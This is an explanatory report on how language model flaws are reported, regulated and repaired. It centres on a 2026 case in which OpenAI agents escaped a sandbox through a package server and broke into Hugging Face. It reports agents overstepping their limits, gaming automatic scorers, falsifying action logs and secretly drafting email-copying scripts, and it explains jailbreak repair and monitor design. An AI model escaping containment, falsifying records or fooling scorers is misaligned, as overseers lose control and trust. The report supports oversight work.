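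A shared centre for reporting language model flaws would probably run into problems. Open-source developers already receive more AI-generated flaw reports than they can handle, and a form that covers bias, privacy and dangerous advice as well as security would attract many more. Reports are also harder to reproduce than with ordinary software because a jailbreak may work only some of the time, so a useful report would have to include the number of attempts and how many succeeded. A report about a biological weapon can also be dangerous to circulate. None of these problems seems to rule out a shared centre, but it would need expert staff to sort the reports and restrict access to some of them.

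The software security practice of reporting a flaw privately before publishing it can also work for language models. In 2023, researchers found that asking ChatGPT to repeat the word "poem" forever sometimes made it print passages of its training data, including people's contact details. They told OpenAI on 30 August and published the finding 90 days later.

### What the law requires

Services Australia needed to know about the Medicare breach so that it could repair its server, while regulators and the public needed to know that OpenAI's agents were breaking into websites. The new AI laws deal mainly with reports to regulators.

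| Law | Deadline for a first report | Status in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, with its code of practice | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | In force |
| California's SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | 72 hours | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

The EU reporting duty applies to general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk", which in practice means the most capable ones. Article 55 of the Act requires only that developers report serious incidents "without undue delay". Specific deadlines come from the code of practice, a voluntary document that developers can follow to show that they comply. The code gives them two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm. Fortune (2026) mistakenly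 attributes deadlines of 15 days, or two for the most severe incidents, to Article 55. The European Commission confirmed in September that OpenAI had sent it an incident report about agents that had taken over pages of a German wiki, but wouldn't say when the report had arrived.

According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, California requires the largest developers to report incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm. The statute also covers some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls. Developers send the reports to the state's emergency office and don't have to publish them. KQED concluded that OpenAI did not have to report the Hugging Face break-in, because nobody was hurt and the law excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running. New York's law will cover similar incidents with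 a shorter reporting deadline.

These deadlines start when the developer learns of an incident, so none would have shortened the 54 days before OpenAI knew about the Medicare breach. If a 15-day limit had applied from 12 August, OpenAI would have had to report by 27 August, two weeks before it did. But reporting to authorities in Brussels or Sacramento would not have repaired the server in Canberra. A duty to notify the affected system's owner would have helped most, together with a duty to monitor test runs so that the developer learns of incidents sooner. Australia is considering mandatory reporting, which OpenAI says it would welcome.

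Developers also have to decide what counts as an incident. SiliconANGLE reports OpenAI as saying that it historically treated misalignment, in which a model does things nobody intended, "largely as a research question". It published such findings as research rather than reporting them to the people affected. In September OpenAI began disclosing these incidents under its own framework, which it can revise at any time. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) describes the first six incidents disclosed under the framework.

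General law may matter more than the specific statutes. On 16 November, California's attorney general sued OpenAI for public nuisance and unfair competition, alleging at least 80 incidents in which the company lost control of its agents, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). No court has tested the claims. OpenAI replied that every major laboratory has this problem and that it has investigated openly. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) points out that American courts judge negligence by what is reasonable, even where a whole industry does less. In 1932 a court faulted a tugboat for lacking a working radio receiver, though few tugs carried one, because a receiver cost so little compared with the cargo. By the same reasoning, a court could hold a developer liable for not monitoring its test runs even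 if its competitors didn't either.

### Ways to repair a model

Once a developer knows of a failure, it can try several repairs. The speeds below are rough and assume that the developer hosts the model.

| Repair | Speed | Precision | Side effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Update a filter | Hours to days | Good against the reported attack and close variants | Blocks some honest requests |
| Retrain the model | Days to months | Hard to predict | Can change unrelated behaviour |
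| Return to an earlier version | About a day | Removes everything the new version introduced | Loses its improvements too |
| Close accounts | Minutes | Exact for the account, poor for the person | Shuts out people banned by mistake |
| Restrict access to a function | Hours | Affects everyone outside the approved group | Honest users lose the function |

The best measurements of repair concern filters. In *Rapid Response* (2024), researchers took one example of each of several jailbreak methods, had a language model write many variations on it, and trained a filter on the variations. New variants of the same methods then succeeded less than a fifteenth as often as before. Simpler repairs, such as blocking text that matches a pattern, did well against the original attacks but worse against variants. The trained filter refused few additional harmless requests, although the researchers warn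 that this was partly because they trained and tested it on conversations from the same collection.

If a repair cuts a jailbreak's success rate from 60% to 4%, a patient attacker can still get through. An attacker making independent attempts would need 74 of them instead of four for a 95% chance of at least one success. Those 70 extra attempts give the developer more chances to notice the attacker and close the account, so filters and account bans work better together than either does alone.

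Filters also refuse fewer requests from honest users than they used to. Anthropic's first version, in early 2025, refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary traffic, while the version in *Constitutional Classifiers++* refuses about 0.05%. At 100 million conversations a day, refusals would fall from 380,000 to 50,000.

Retraining changes the model itself, but a developer can't confine the change to one behaviour. On 18 November OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorized address, but the agent never ran them. OpenAI suspects that this was a side effect of training meant to help models resist instructions planted by outsiders, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*.

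When a new version causes a problem, restoring the previous one is safer. In April 2025, an update made ChatGPT flatter its users and endorse bad ideas. OpenAI began rolling it back three days later and finished within about a day. Some of its expert testers had felt the new version's behaviour was slightly off, but the company released it because the measured results looked good.

Many repairs block a method of attack without fixing the underlying weakness. OpenAI could stop ChatGPT from repeating one word forever, but the model still had memorized training data that another request might bring out.

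A developer therefore has to test the repair with new attacks as well as the reported one. If 300 new variants of the reported attack all fail, the rule of three puts the success rate of such variants below 1%, but this estimate doesn't apply to attacks that use a different method. *Constitutional Classifiers++* warns that teams who rely on automatically generated tests can end up with a filter that works only on those tests, and recommends regular attacks by people. It also reports that bugs in the surrounding software could act as jailbreaks however good the filter was, so the test has to cover the whole service as people use it.

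### How a repair failed before the Hugging Face break-in

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI tested how well its models could attack software. It switched off their cyber safeguards for the test and put them in a sandbox, an isolated environment with no direct internet connection. The models could still download software packages from an internal server, and they used that server to get out of the sandbox.

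OpenAI had several warnings. On 26 May, an internal team saw agents leaving messages for each other on the server and reaching the internet. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alarm, and investigators traced it to the hacking test, but on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop. On 5 July, after agents had overloaded the server, responders found that the agents had taken control of it.

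This time OpenAI rebuilt the server, removed a shared password and blocked the route the agents had used. Agents tried three times on 6 July to get out through the rebuilt server and failed, so the repair would probably have passed a test that day. OpenAI resumed its hacking tests on 7 July. Less than two days after the rebuilt server came online, agents got onto the internet again through a flaw nobody had known about. The leaders responsible for incident response hadn't realized how much the agents were cooperating. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that OpenAI missed several signs and failed to act on others.

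The agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face itself stopped the intrusion and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI connected the attack to its own models on 20 July and stopped all training and use of the main model on 25 July.

OpenAI has since expanded its automatic monitoring of what models write as they reason. The system is meant to notify staff within 30 minutes of suspicious activity. For the most serious alarms, staff are supposed to pause the work if they can't rule out a real problem within another 30 minutes. OpenAI says this system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, because many agents wrote openly about what they were doing, but it is easier to design an alarm for an attack that has already happened. The rule about pausing is probably the more valuable change, because in June the alarm worked and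 people decided to let the test continue.

### The outside investigation

OpenAI invited two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, to study the agents' behaviour. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack.

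OpenAI's report describes agents that cheated by looking for the solutions to their tests. The outside investigators concluded that the agents were mostly trying to learn how the automatic scoring worked so that they could fool it. Many had received impossible tasks by mistake. This difference affects the repair, because hiding the solutions better would do little to stop agents from trying to fool the scorer, while removing impossible tasks would take away much of their reason to try.

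The investigation also found that agents had successfully falsified some of the record of their actions in about 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues evaluated, though only on a small scale. The agents were trying to deceive the scorer, not people, but the false entries could also deceive a monitor that reads the same record.

The investigators had six days at OpenAI's offices and more than a thousand transcripts. They took no payment, but OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report and limited its scope mostly to one week. That excluded the earlier warnings, the agents' later takeover of parts of OpenAI's own systems, and the company's repairs. Buck Shlegeris, who leads Redwood Research, said the investigation arguably missed the most important parts, according to The Indian Express article *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*.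 The investigators used AI models to read the long transcripts and found that the models too readily treated what the agents had written as true.

After an air crash, government investigators decide what to examine, and the manufacturer can't edit their findings. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR has proposed that AI companies log incidents and let independent researchers lead, or at least thoroughly review, investigations of the worst ones. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI agreed in November to give four outside organizations access to internal models and monitoring systems. This access should allow longer and deeper studies, but OpenAI still chooses the assessors and agrees with each one on what it will study.

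### Restricting GPT-6 Astra's cyber functions

Developers can also limit who gets access to a dangerous ability. In September 2026, OpenAI classed GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the "Critical" level of cyber risk, the highest in its framework. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests, and only a small group of approved testers can use the full cyber functions. OpenAI plans to widen access in stages through its Daybreak programme. The Vanguard USA reports that by November OpenAI had opened a specialized model, GPT-6 Cyber, to some Daybreak customers after the model found 81 new flaws in the Firefox browser.

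This resembles the programme under which natalizumab returned to the market. In both cases, people who can benefit from something dangerous get it under supervision. OpenAI can check each request, just as a nurse asks a patient about symptoms before each infusion, and can end a customer's access immediately.

The drug programme had some advantages, because a dose of natalizumab can harm only the patient who takes it and can't be reused, whereas a working attack can be copied and used against people who never agreed to the risk. An intruder can also use an approved customer's account if the password leaks. The agents that attacked Hugging Face partly used working credentials that they found on the public internet.

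A small programme also produces little evidence. Doctors learned which natalizumab patients were most at risk by following about 100,000 of them. If OpenAI approved 100 organizations and none misused the model in a year, OpenAI could conclude from the rule of three only that the yearly rate of misuse was below about 3% per organization. This is a reason to widen access slowly, but if access widens too slowly, volunteers who maintain important software may have to wait for a tool that would find flaws in their code before attackers do.

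Restricting access limits who can use a model, but it doesn't stop the model from going beyond its instructions. In the Hugging Face attack, for example, only OpenAI had access to the main model. To guard against this danger, approved customers need the same isolation and monitoring that OpenAI has been adding to its own laboratory.

### When the first failure is irreversible

Repair limits harm that recurs. If a failure injures ten people a day, repairing it after two days instead of 88 reduces the number of injuries from 880 to 20. But critics of relying on monitoring are right that if the first failure is an attack that kills thousands, even a perfect repair an hour later saves none of them.

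Large disasters often follow smaller failures, so a developer may be able to prevent one by acting on earlier warnings. If a catastrophe comes after five warnings and the developer has a 50% chance of acting properly on each, it will mishandle all five only about 3% of the time (0.5^5), assuming the chances are independent. They may not be, though. A company that regards misbehaviour as a research matter may treat every warning the same way, in which case five warnings give little more protection than one.

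Monitoring can also interrupt an attack that takes time. The agents reached the internet on 8 July and broke into Hugging Face on 11 July, so OpenAI had about three days to stop them. People planning a biological attack would probably need weeks of help, and detecting them on any one day could prevent the harm if the developer acted on it.

Neither reply applies when the harmful step is quick and gives no visible warning. The clearest case is publishing the weights of a model that can help make a biological weapon. A developer could first offer the model as a hosted service and study how people misuse it, but that record would understate the danger of publishing the weights, because users could then remove the safeguards. The developer needs evidence that publishing the weights is safe before doing so.
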